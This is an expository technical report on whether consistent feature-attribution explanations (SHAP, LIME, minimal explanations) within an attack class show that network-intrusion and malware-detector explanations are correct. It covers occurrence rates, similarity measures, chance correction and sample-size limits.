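# Consistency of Feature-Based Explanations Within an Attack Class, and Whether It Shows That They Are Correct

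## What is being explained, and what "consistent" and "correct" can mean

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of attack, and a malware detector does the same for programs. Many of these systems now contain a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. The classifier usually outputs only a verdict, but analysts want reasons before they block an address or take a machine offline. Researchers therefore add explanation methods, which list the input features behind each verdict. The correct list is rarely known, so one common way to judge these explanations is to collect them for many attacks of the same kind and check whether the same features recur.

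### From a network flow to an explained alert

The usual unit of network data is the flow, a summary record of one exchange between two machines. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, worked partly with 5G-NIDD, a public dataset from a 5G test network. Each flow in the dataset is a row of 92 values. Among these, Dur is the length of the flow in seconds, and SrcBytes is the number of bytes the source sent. sTtl is the time-to-live value on packets from the source, a counter that each router lowers by one. Seq is the flow's sequence number, and Offset is the fragmentation offset in the packet header. The dataset's documentation did not explain some of these names, so the two researchers had to work out their meanings.

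A classifier made of 100 decision trees takes the row and returns "benign" or "malicious". A flow classified as malicious is an alert, whether or not an attack took place. An explanation method then takes the row and the model and returns the features that led to the answer, which is called "feature attribution". Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani mostly explained true alerts, reasoning that an operator can act on those, whereas a missed attack never reaches the operator.

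The dataset also gives each malicious flow a finer label, which defines its attack class. Five of the eight classes in 5G-NIDD are denial-of-service attacks, including the SYN flood, in which the attacker sends many connection requests but never completes the handshake, filling the target with half-open connections. The other three are port scans, which probe a machine to find which ports answer. In the 5G study, the classifier learned only to separate benign from malicious flows, and the researchers used the class labels only to group the explanations afterwards. Training therefore did not reward the model for treating SYN floods alike or for distinguishing them from scans.

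For malware, the corresponding group is the family, a set of samples that share malicious behaviour. Android apps in the GingerMaster family, for example, generally gain full control of the phone, steal sensitive information and send it to a remote server. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) represented each Android app as 295 zeros and ones, which record whether the app contains certain programming-interface calls, permissions and intents (messages that request an action). Experts sorted one of the five datasets into families by hand. In the other four, a sample got the family name on which more than half of the antivirus scanners agreed, after the datasets' compilers had reconciled spellings such as Plankton and Plangton. Fan and colleagues trained some classifiers only to detect malware and others to identify the family. The second task encourages a model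 to use whatever features the members of a family have in common.

### What the explanation methods return

SHAP gives every feature a signed number. The method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the calculation as a process of revealing the input's features one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes to the model's expected output, and averaging over every possible order. With $F$ for the set of all features and $f(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

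$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For example, a toy detector with two features might have an average output of 0.3 when neither is known, 0.7 with Seq alone, 0.4 with sTtl alone and 0.9 with both. Seq adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.45. The score for sTtl, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The two scores add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.3 to 0.9. A score is positive if the feature pushed the output towards "malicious" and negative if it pushed the other way.

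LIME also returns signed scores, but they are the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs. To fit this model, LIME makes altered copies of the input and runs the classifier on each, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, used 500 copies per input, made by setting random entries to zero. For one app that a classifier had flagged as malware, Fan and colleagues got a LIME score of 0.0234 for a call that reads the phone's subscriber number and −0.0109 for a call that adds an element to the screen. Whether such scores describe the classifier depends on how well the linear model matches it near that input.

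A minimal explanation is a set of feature values without scores. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes it as "a minimal set of features sufficient to guarantee a given prediction". For a 5G flow, it might be one value of Seq and one of sTtl, which would mean that the model classifies any flow with those two values as malicious, whatever the values of the other 90 features. Other names for it are abductive explanation and prime implicant explanation. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani computed theirs with VoTE-XAI, a tool that proves the guarantee from the structure of the trees. One alert can have many valid minimal explanations.

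These outputs are hard to compare directly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 24 of them considered the raw scores of different methods not comparable. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

### Five kinds of consistency

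Papers in this field use "stability", "robustness" and "consistency" interchangeably for at least five different comparisons, so two papers can both report high stability but have measured different things.

| What changes between the explanations | Plain term | Authors' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run: same alert, same model, same method | Repeatability | "Stability" (Warnecke and colleagues) |
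| The input, by a small amount | Stability under small input changes | "Stability" (Tolay), "robustness" (Kalakoti and colleagues) |
| The alert, within one attack class | Within-class consistency | "Stability" (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani), "robustness" (Fan and colleagues) |
| The explanation method | Agreement between methods | "Consistency" (Fan and colleagues) |
| The trained model | Retraining stability | "Stability" (Fan and colleagues) |

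This report is about within-class consistency. The other four need to be kept separate from it because a good or bad result on one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

Repeatability depends on randomness inside the method. Sampling-based versions of SHAP draw random subsets or background data, so a different random seed can give different scores for the same input and model (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Warnecke and colleagues measured how far the top ten features overlapped between runs on an Android malware detector. The average overlap was 0.48 for LIME and 0.257 for SHAP, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to compute SHAP values exactly for tree models, which removes this problem. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used that exact version, so sampling noise cannot explain any differences in SHAP scores between alerts of the same class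 in their study.

Some tests measure whether an explanation stays similar after a small input change that should not affect it. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, slightly altered selected traffic features and kept only the altered flows for which the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence in an attack changed by at most 0.05. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, call the same kind of property robustness. Two SYN floods from the same dataset can differ by much more than these small changes, so a method may pass this test and still give them different explanations.

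Explanation methods often disagree, sometimes sharply. Fan and colleagues applied five methods to one classifier and found an average overlap below 0.3. For one app, LIME gave the permission to read text messages a positive score and SHAP gave it a negative one. If both scores are meant to measure the same thing, at most one of the signs can be right, but it is not obvious that they are.

Retraining changes the model, so a changed explanation may accurately reflect a difference in what the models do, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also points out. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, trained decision trees with different random seeds. The top three features changed from seed to seed on an older denial-of-service dataset, but Seq and sTtl stayed in the first two places on the 5G data.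 *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises against treating models as interchangeable just because their accuracy is similar, and recommends comparing their feature attributions as well.

Even a single paper can mix these senses. Fan and colleagues argue for "stability" because an analyst would be confused if several runs on the same input gave different explanations, which is repeatability. They then measure it on random forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which is retraining stability. Lundberg and colleagues use "consistency" in another sense, as a mathematical property of the scoring rule. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score must not go down.

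### Correct about the model, correct about the attack

"Correct" has two meanings in this literature, and they matter more than the five meanings above. An explanation is faithful if the features it lists are the ones the model's prediction depends on. It is domain-valid if those features reflect how the attack works. Kalakoti and colleagues call these properties "faithfulness" and "reliability" and assess them separately. They assess faithfulness by looking at the model's behaviour. To assess reliability, they asked analysts at the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology which features decide whether an alert matters, and compared the explanations with the five features the analysts listed.

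An explanation can be faithful to a detector without revealing anything about the attack, and a detector of malicious PDF files is a likely example. Warnecke and colleagues explained its decisions with Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the internal gradients of a neural network. Two counts of JavaScript elements ranked high, which makes sense because attackers often use JavaScript in malicious documents. But the top features also included count_trailer, the number of trailer sections in the file, which a reader program uses to find the document's contents. The researchers saw hardly any connection between this feature and security, and judged it an artifact of the dataset. There is still decent evidence that the explanations were faithful to the detector. When the researchers deleted features in the order of their scores, the network's support for its original answer had collapsed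 after 25 of the 135. This test supports the ranking as a whole and only indirectly the place of count_trailer in it, so the feature probably influenced the detector, but this is not proven. If it did, an analyst who reads "count_trailer" in an explanation learns something true about the detector but nothing about the attack.

The opposite error is also possible. If the network flagged a file because of its trailers but the explanation listed JavaScript, the explanation would look sensible to an analyst and be wrong about the model. This error is probably harder to catch than the first, because the analyst would have no reason to check the explanation.

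### Why agreement looks like a sign of truth

The case for within-class consistency starts from the reasonable idea that alerts from the same attack should have the same reasons behind them. Fan and colleagues argued that samples in one malware family behave maliciously in the same way, so their explanations should be highly similar, and those of different families highly different. Warnecke and colleagues instead took agreement between explanations to demonstrate that a network had learned a discriminative pattern. The network detected malware from the raw instructions of Android apps, and two of their explanation methods picked out identical instruction sequences for all members of each of three malware families. Their argument did not rest on agreement alone, because they also read the code and found that the GoldDream family's sequence sat in the routine that intercepts text messages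 and phone calls.

Explanations within an attack class will tend to agree if the attacks share a mechanism, the model detects them by that mechanism, and the explanations report what the model used. People want to infer the second and third conditions from the agreement, but that inference is only as good as the case against other causes of agreement. For example, if a laboratory launched all its SYN floods from one machine, every flow might carry the same sTtl value, and the model might use it. A perfectly faithful method would then list sTtl every time, although the value has nothing to do with flooding.

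Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani accept the intuition but also note its limit. They write that reliability "rests on stability", by which they mean similar explanations for instances of the same attack class. (Kalakoti and colleagues use "reliability" to mean agreement with analysts' knowledge.) They add that even with stable explanations "a further concern is correctness", which they define here as agreement with known attack mechanics, or domain validity. They treat faithfulness separately and say that a minimal explanation is logically correct, but only relative to the model. Tolay, writing about small input changes rather than attack classes, says more directly that an attribution can stay stable while the model relies on features that neither cause the attack nor make sense as signs of it.

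## Computing occurrence rates and telling shared features from specific ones

To measure within-class consistency, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose some alerts from each attack class.
2. Run the explanation method on each alert.
3. Reduce each explanation to a set of features, for example the three with the highest scores.
4. Count, for each class, how many of these sets contain each feature.

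The count divided by the number of alerts is the occurrence rate. If class $c$ has $n_c$ alerts and feature $j$ appears in the explanations of $m_{j,c}$ of them, then

$$r_{j,c} = \frac{m_{j,c}}{n_c}.$$

A feature that appears in the explanations of 9 out of 10 SYN floods has an occurrence rate of 0.9 in that class. The counting is easy, but the choices made in steps 1 and 3 can change the rates a great deal.

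### Which alerts to explain

A researcher can group alerts by their true class or by the class that the model predicted. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explained only true positives, meaning attacks that the detector had flagged. They took 11 alerts per class from 5G-NIDD, 8 per class from MSA (attacks on 4G and 5G signalling), and 25 per class from PFCP (attacks on the protocol that controls packet forwarding in the 5G core). No dataset contributed more than 100 alerts, which kept it feasible to check every explanation by hand.

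Rates from such a sample describe only the attacks the detector catches. If a detector recognises SYN floods by their Seq value and misses the many that have an unusual value, Seq can still have a rate of 100% among the true positives. On 5G-NIDD this makes almost no difference, because the detector missed only 35 of the 147,341 malicious flows in the test set.

Fan and colleagues instead grouped all test apps by the family that the classifier predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct. On one of their datasets, the random forest named the correct family for 81% of the apps, so nearly a fifth were in the wrong group. This grouping suits questions about the model, because each explanation gives the reasons for the predicted family. It is less suitable for questions about the attack, because an app from another family may be in the group only because it has the features that the model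 uses. Its explanation will then agree with the others and raise the occurrence rates. Grouping by predicted family is also impossible when a detector outputs only "benign" or "malicious", as in the 5G study.

### Which features to keep

A minimal explanation is already a set of features, but SHAP and LIME return scores, so someone has to decide which features belong in the explanation. A common choice is to keep the $k$ features with the highest scores, but nothing in the model or the attack determines $k$. Fan and colleagues repeated their calculations for each $k$ from 1 to 20 and reported detailed results for each family at $k = 5$. Subasi and colleagues kept three features, which made it easier to see what a given set contributed.

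The rates can depend heavily on $k$. Suppose SynAck, the delay before the target answers a connection request, ranks third in four of ten SYN floods and fourth in the other six. Its rate is 40% at $k = 3$ and 100% at $k = 4$, although the explanations are the same. Raising $k$ never lowers a rate, and every rate is 100% when $k$ equals the total number of features. It therefore makes little sense to compare rates from studies that used different values of $k$.

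With a fixed $k$, the rates in a class also add up to $k$, because each alert contributes exactly $k$ features. One feature's rate can therefore rise only if another's falls. If the same two features rank first and second for every attack in the dataset, then $k = 3$ leaves only one place for a feature that distinguishes one attack from another.

The alternative is to keep every feature whose score exceeds a threshold and let the size of the set vary. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani kept every feature with a positive SHAP score, reasoning that a higher threshold would be arbitrary and might discard something relevant. This left 20 to 25 of the 92 features for each 5G-NIDD flow. But zero is also a threshold, and using it counts a feature with a score of 0.001 as much as one with a score of 4. A feature whose score hovers around zero will also drop in and out of the set for no good reason. Uccello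 and Nadjm-Tehrani used these sets to measure explanation length. To judge SHAP's consistency, they compared each feature's lowest, mean and highest score within a class, which avoids this problem.

Average scores and occurrence rates measure different things, though both can produce a list of "top features". *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value over 600 explained flows. In such a ranking, a feature that scores 5 in two out of ten alerts and 0 in the others has a mean of 1. It ranks above a feature that scores 0.6 in all ten, although only the second feature is shared by all the alerts. Absolute values also hide the sign, so a feature can rank high by pushing many alerts towards "benign".

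### Shared, class-specific and instance-specific features

The rates for every feature in every class form a table. The invented example below has three attack classes with ten alerts each, and $k = 3$, so each column adds up to 3.

| Feature | SYN flood | UDP flood | SYN scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq (sequence number) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| udp (flow uses the UDP protocol) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| sMeanPktSz (mean packet size from the source) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
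| SynAck (delay before the target answers) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dur (duration) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Load (bits per second) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss (packets lost) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Seq is a shared feature because it has a high occurrence rate in every attack class. An analyst who sees it in an explanation learns that the flow looks malicious but not what kind of attack it is. The udp feature indicates a UDP flood. Load and Loss are instance-specific because they appear in a few explanations and aren't typical of any class.

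A simple way to make this explicit is to take the rate in one class and subtract the highest rate in any other:

$$g_{j,c} = r_{j,c} - \max_{c' \neq c} r_{j,c'}.$$

The margin is 0.9 for udp in UDP floods and 0.7 for sMeanPktSz in SYN floods. A researcher might call a feature shared if its rate is at least 0.8 in every class, and class-specific if its rate is at least 0.8 in one class with a margin of at least 0.5. A feature would be instance-specific if it appears at least once but its rate never exceeds 0.2 in any class.

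SynAck fails this rule for both SYN floods (margin −0.1) and SYN scans (margin 0.1), yet it clearly separates these two attacks from UDP floods. Comparing groups of classes solves this problem. Subtracting the highest rate outside the group from the lowest rate inside it gives SynAck a margin of 0.8. A feature is specific only relative to the other attacks in the dataset. If the dataset had contained no SYN scans, SynAck would have had a margin of 0.8 for SYN floods alone, even with the same explanations for the remaining attacks.

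The cut-offs are conventions. With the values above, Dur belongs to no category, but it becomes specific to UDP floods and SYN scans if "high" means 0.6 instead of 0.8. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used a cut-off of 80% when they charted the most frequent features in two of their datasets, and 30% for the third, where few features would have reached 80%. Their tables list sMeanPktSz as attack-specific even though its rate, counted over all minimal explanations of each alert, is 100% in four of the eight attack classes. That use of "attack-specific" is defensible, but a stricter rule would exclude the feature.

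Low and middling rates are harder to interpret than high ones. Among ten explanations, a rate of 0.1 may come from one unusual attack with its own reason for the alert, or from a feature that ranked just below the cut-off in the other nine. Looking at the ranks will usually settle which it is. Redundant features are another common cause of such rates. In 5G-NIDD, sHops is 255 minus sTtl, and Rate contains the same numbers as Load. If half the explanations in a class list sTtl and the other half list sHops, each feature has a rate of 0.5, though every explanation contains the same information. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) describes an experiment in which SHAP credit moved from original features to exact copies added to malware data. It is better to merge exact copies before counting. For features that are similar but not identical,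 *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several similarity measures that account for the resemblance.

A single rate for all attacks cannot separate the three kinds of feature. Fan and colleagues calculated one for malware detection, counting a feature only if changing it had helped to flip the verdict. With LIME, the call that reads the phone's subscriber number had a rate of 71% in one dataset. It could have been counted in about 71% of the apps in every family, or in all the apps of some families and none of the others. Telling these cases apart requires a table of rates by family.

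Martins, Goldschmidt and Salles (2026), in *Feature Relevance is Contextual*, sort features with one number instead of a table. They first give each feature a relevance score $w$ for each class in a set of classes $C$, using measures such as information gain or SHAP, and then calculate a Feature Stability Index from the differences between classes:

$$\mathrm{FSI}(j) = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{c_1, c_2 \in C} \bigl|w_j^{(c_1)} - w_j^{(c_2)}\bigr|.$$

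A high value is meant to indicate a general feature and a low value a specialist one. But the index measures only how much the scores differ, not how high they are. With the rates from the table above in place of $w$, udp gets 0.60, while Seq and Load both get 0.96 because each occurs at a similar rate everywhere, even though one is common and the other rare. The index therefore needs to be read alongside the average rate. Martins and colleagues also warn that a low value can come from class imbalance or the way a dataset was built, and recommend checking low values against knowledge of the protocol.

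### Comparing explanations in pairs

Many researchers want one number for a whole class, and usually get it by comparing the explanations two at a time and averaging. For two sets of features $A$ and $B$, the two most familiar measures are

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \mathrm{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Dice and Jaccard scores are both 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Two sets of three features that share two have a Dice score of 0.67 and a Jaccard score of 0.50, so a reader needs to know which measure a study used. Fan and colleagues used Dice. Some of their methods return rules of varying length, so they kept the whole rule when it had fewer than $k$ features. For example, a four-feature rule and a five-feature list with one feature in common have a Dice score of $2/(4+5) = 0.22$.

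High similarity within a class proves little if explanations from different classes are just as similar. A useless method that returned the same five features for every input would get a perfect score. Fan and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity between classes. For alert $i$, let $S_i$ be the other alerts in the same class and $D_i$ the alerts in all other classes. The score is

$$\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} \mathrm{sim}(i,j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{t \in D_i} \mathrm{sim}(i,t),$$

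and its average over all alerts lies between −1 and 1. The useless method gets 0. Alert $i$ must not be a member of $S_i$, since it matches itself perfectly. In a family of seven apps, that alone would guarantee a within-class similarity of at least 0.14.

For the SYN floods in the invented table, the mean Dice score is 0.81 within the class and 0.52 with the other two classes, a difference of 0.29. The feature Seq accounts for 0.32 of the 0.52. A low difference can therefore mean that the explanations are muddled, or that the model uses one feature for every kind of attack and the method correctly reports it. These two cases can be distinguished from the occurrence rates but not from the score alone. Large classes also dominate the score because it is averaged over alerts. In the dataset for which Fan and colleagues published scores by family, 752 of the 4,213 test apps belonged to a single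 family, FakeInst.

ReCo, short for relative consistency, is a related measure from image recognition. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, trained five models on different parts of a dataset and measured the distance between their explanations of the same image. One group of distances came from pairs of models that had both classified the image correctly, and the other from pairs in which only one had. ReCo measures how well a single cut-off $\gamma$ separates the two groups:

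$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) + \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) - 1.$$

Here TPR is the share of the distances up to $\gamma$ that belong to the first group, and TNR is the share of the distances above $\gamma$ that belong to the second. A score of 1 means perfect separation. The same formula would work with same-class pairs of alerts as one group and different-class pairs as the other. But ReCo compares one input across several models, so it is closer to retraining stability than to within-class consistency.

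Fel and colleagues deliberately avoided comparing explanations of different images, because two explanations can highlight the same pixels when the images show different things there, or different pixels when the same object has moved. This objection is weaker for network flows, where a column always holds the same quantity, but it still applies. Two explanations may both list sTtl when its value is unusually high in one flow and unusually low in the other, and they look identical after step 3 reduces them to sets.

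### Correcting for chance

Random sets overlap too. If two explanations each contained $k$ features picked blindly from $d$, any feature in the first would have a probability of $k/d$ of being in the second, so the expected Dice score would be $k/d$. Rescaling a Dice score $S$ removes this head start:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - k/d}{1 - k/d}.$$

The corrected score is about 0 for random sets and exactly 1 for identical ones. Kuncheva (2007) proposed this index in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* for a related problem. A feature selection algorithm picks the inputs that a model will use, and researchers want to know whether it picks the same ones when the data change slightly. The formula needs only sets of equal size, so it also works for explanations. In Kuncheva's example, two lists drawn from ten features share two of their top three. Their Dice score is 0.67, but random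 lists would average 0.30, so the corrected score is 0.52.

The correction matters more when each explanation contains a larger share of the features. For five out of 295 features, as in the Android study, the expected score is below 0.02, so the correction hardly matters. For 23 out of 92 features, which is typical of the sets of positive SHAP scores in the 5G study, the expected score is 0.25. A Dice score of 0.4 between such sets should therefore not be read as moderate agreement without the correction.

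The formula assumes that any of the $d$ features could have appeared, which is often false. A tree model, for example, may never use most of its inputs. Suppose explanations with ten features have a mean Dice score of 0.50. With $d = 92$, the corrected score is 0.44. If the model uses only 30 of the 92 features, random choice among those 30 is the fairer comparison, and the corrected score falls to 0.25. The number of features the model uses is therefore probably the better value for $d$.

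When explanations vary in size, there is no single $k$. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 existing measures and found none with all five properties that they considered necessary, among them a correction for chance and the ability to handle sets of different sizes. They proposed a measure that has all five. In terms of the rates $r_j$ of one class with $n$ alerts and a mean explanation size of $\bar{k}$, it is

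$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{n}{n-1}\, r_j(1-r_j)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{d}\right)}.$$

The numerator is small when every rate is close to 0 or 1, so that each feature appears in nearly all the explanations or nearly none. The denominator is the numerator's average value for random sets of the same sizes. When $k$ is fixed, the measure equals Kuncheva's index.

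Nogueira and colleagues adopted a scale from research on agreement between human raters, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Kuncheva suggested 0.5 as the threshold between low and high stability, based on an exploratory experiment with ten datasets. These thresholds have no special meaning for explanations of attacks.

### What the average cannot show

The mean Dice score looks like a second piece of evidence next to the occurrence rates, but with a fixed $k$ it is just a summary of them. In that case, the Dice score of a pair is the number of features they share divided by $k$. To average it over a class, one can go through the features instead of the pairs. If feature $j$ appears in $m_j$ of the $n$ explanations, then $m_j(m_j-1)/2$ pairs have it in common, out of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs altogether. Adding up the features gives

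$$\text{mean Dice} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which features appear together. Nogueira and colleagues proved an equivalent result for the mean overlap between sets of any size. Similarly, the mean Dice score between two classes is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j r_{j,c}\,r_{j,c'}$, so anyone with the table of rates and the number of alerts can also calculate the within-minus-between score. If explanations vary in size, the rates alone no longer determine the mean Dice score, because each pair has its own denominator.

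Two very different classes can therefore have the same rates and the same mean score. Take ten alerts with three features each. Feature A appears in all ten explanations, and B, C, D and E appear in five each. The mean Dice score is

$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{10 \cdot 9 + 4 \cdot (5 \cdot 4)}{10 \cdot 9} = 0.63.$$

The class might split cleanly, with {A, B, C} as the explanation for five alerts and {A, D, E} for the other five. Or the features might mix, so that every alert's explanation contains A and two of the other four features. In one such mixture, the pairs BC, DE, BD and CE appear twice each, and BE and CD once each. The 45 pairs of alerts then compare as follows.

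| | Pairs with Dice 1 | Pairs with Dice 2/3 | Pairs with Dice 1/3 | Mean Dice | Standard deviation | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split class | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Mixed class | 4 | 32 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

In the split class, any two alerts either match completely or share only A. The spread of the pairwise scores shows this, and a clustering algorithm would find two groups of five. Mean Jaccard differs between the two cases because it gives extra weight to identical pairs, but one could not infer the split from a value of 0.56 alone.

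In the split class, B and C each have a rate of 50%, which looks like weak consistency, but each has a rate of 100% within its own half of the alerts. An analyst could therefore write two precise descriptions of the attack instead of one vague one. The split may exist because the attackers used two different tools or because the label covers two variants.

Splits of this kind are plausible in real data. *SAGEGAN* (2026), which describes a malware detector, notes that families whose samples scatter widely may contain structurally distinct subgroups. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) similarly looks for sub-classes of harmless traffic under the single label "benign" and uses SHAP to check whether different features matter for each. But a split in the explanations does not prove that a class contains two kinds of attack. If D and E were near-copies of B and C, the same pattern could appear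 in a class with only one kind.

### How much a small sample can show

Explaining alerts and checking the explanations by hand takes time, so samples are often small. A feature that appears in every explanation has an observed rate of 100%, but its true rate in the class may be lower. The exact binomial method gives a lower limit for the true rate, which is the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. This limit is the rate $p$ at which the feature would appear in all $n$ explanations with a probability of only 2.5%, so $p^n = 0.025$. The limit is about 63% for 8 out of 8 alerts, 72% for 11 out of 11, and 86% for 25 out of 25.

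The 5G study has samples of these sizes for each class, so a feature found in all eight alerts for an attack class in MSA might be missing from more than a third of such alerts in general. This is decent evidence that the feature is common, but not that it is always present.

Differences between classes are even less certain. If a feature appears in 11 of 11 alerts in one class and 8 of 11 in another, the margin is 0.27, but the 95% interval for the second class runs from 39% to 94%. Even if both classes had the same true rate, the three alerts without the feature would all fall into one class about one time in five. A result of 11 of 11 against 0 of 11 is stronger evidence of a real difference, since the upper limit for the second class is only 28%.

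A table for 92 features and eight attack classes contains 736 rates, so a search for large margins will find some that are due to luck. A sensible precaution is to pick the class-specific features using half of the alerts and recalculate their margins using the other half.

Nogueira and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for their overall measure. In simulations with 100 sets of features, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. The method relies on a normal approximation, which fails when all the explanations in a class are identical, the result people most want to report. The estimated variance is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even with only eight alerts. The binomial limits for individual features remain usable in that case.

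Both kinds of interval assume that the alerts are independent, and in network data this is often the most doubtful assumption. A flood consists of thousands of nearly identical flows sent by the same tool within minutes, so 11 of them may hold little more information than one. If 11 alerts came from only four attacks, and all the flows within an attack were practically the same, the effective sample size would be four, and the lower limit for a feature found in every alert would be 40% instead of 72%.

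Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani removed duplicate rows from their datasets before training. This helps, but 5G-NIDD includes each flow's start time as a feature, so two flows that differ only in start time still count as different rows. Their sampling procedure could also draw the same alert more than once if a class had too few alerts. That would hardly have affected 5G-NIDD, which had 147,306 true positives, but it could matter for rare attacks in a smaller dataset.

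Malware has the same problem, since many samples in a family can be slight variations of one program. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), which explains a detector that treats malware files as images, averages all the images in each class. The averages were generally sharp, which means the samples in a class varied very little. The network could therefore identify a class by any quirk its samples shared. Because the samples are nearly the same, their explanations would agree almost regardless of quality.

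The best remedy is to draw alerts from separate attacks, launched at different times and from different machines, and to use the number of attacks as the sample size. If the dataset does not identify separate attacks, a researcher can cluster near-identical inputs and explain one from each cluster. It also helps to report the similarity of the inputs alongside that of the explanations, because a mean Dice score of 0.9 is much more informative for a class of varied attacks than for one of near-copies.

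## What a rate means when every minimal explanation is counted

So far, this report has considered one explanation per alert, but a single alert can have hundreds of minimal explanations. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted features across all the minimal explanations they could compute, so their rates measure something different from how often a feature ranks in SHAP's top three.

### Sufficient sets and minimal ones

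Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, state the exact conditions for a minimal explanation. For an alert with values $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and prediction $d$, a set of features $E$ is sufficient (they call it "valid") if fixing its values guarantees the prediction, so that for every input $x$,

$$\Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = c_i\Bigr) \Rightarrow f(x) = d.$$

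It is also minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient:

$$\forall A \subsetneq E:\quad \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in A} x_i = c_i\Bigr) \not\Rightarrow f(x) = d.$$

The formula in the 5G study is missing the stroke that negates the arrow, so as written it requires every smaller set to be sufficient too. But the text around the formula matches the definition used here.

A minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest one. Törnblom and colleagues illustrate minimal explanations with a small decision tree trained on the permissions of Android apps, in which a positive output means malware. If an app can send text messages, the tree outputs 0.34 when the app can also install packages and −0.19 when it can't. If the app can't send text messages, the tree outputs 0.06 when the app can uninstall shortcuts and −0.58 when it can't.

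An app with all three permissions has two minimal explanations. One is the permissions to install packages and send texts, which guarantee an output of 0.34. The other is the permissions to install packages and uninstall shortcuts, which guarantee an output of either 0.34 or 0.06.

### How VoTE-XAI finds one

VoTE-XAI uses a procedure called a deletion filter:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the alert.
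2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Check whether the prediction must still be the same.
4. If so, leave the feature free. If not, fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature.

The features still fixed at the end form a minimal explanation. One pass is enough, because a feature needed for the guarantee at one step is still needed later, when more features are free. 5G-NIDD has 92 features, so the pass takes at most 92 checks.

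Step 3 has to cover too many inputs to run one by one, so the checker calculates the lowest and highest output that each tree could give and sums each across the trees. If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the question is settled. Otherwise, the checker divides the inputs according to the branches of one tree and tries again on each part.

Törnblom and colleagues work through an example with three trees, six permissions and an app that requests all six. They let the permissions to install packages and to read contacts vary, and keep the other four fixed. The total output could then be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, a range that includes both benign and malware scores. Apps that can install packages all score at least 0.03, which counts as malware. But an app that can read contacts and cannot install packages scores about −0.5, which is benign. The other four permissions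 are therefore not sufficient to guarantee a malware classification.

Törnblom and colleagues prove that their checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an insufficient set of features, and complete, meaning that it never rejects a sufficient one. Explanations could otherwise be false or include features they don't need. When they compared their results with those of an older tool, they could construct counterexamples to two of that tool's explanations. They suspect that the tool treated the numbers in the trees as exact, whereas the model rounds them.

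### When the order of the features decides

Suppose a detector flags a flow if "(a and b) or (a and c)" is true, and all three features are true in an alert. The minimal explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}. A deletion filter that tests the features in alphabetical order cannot free a, because the alert depends on it. It can free b, since a and c still guarantee the prediction. It must then keep c, so it returns {a, c}.

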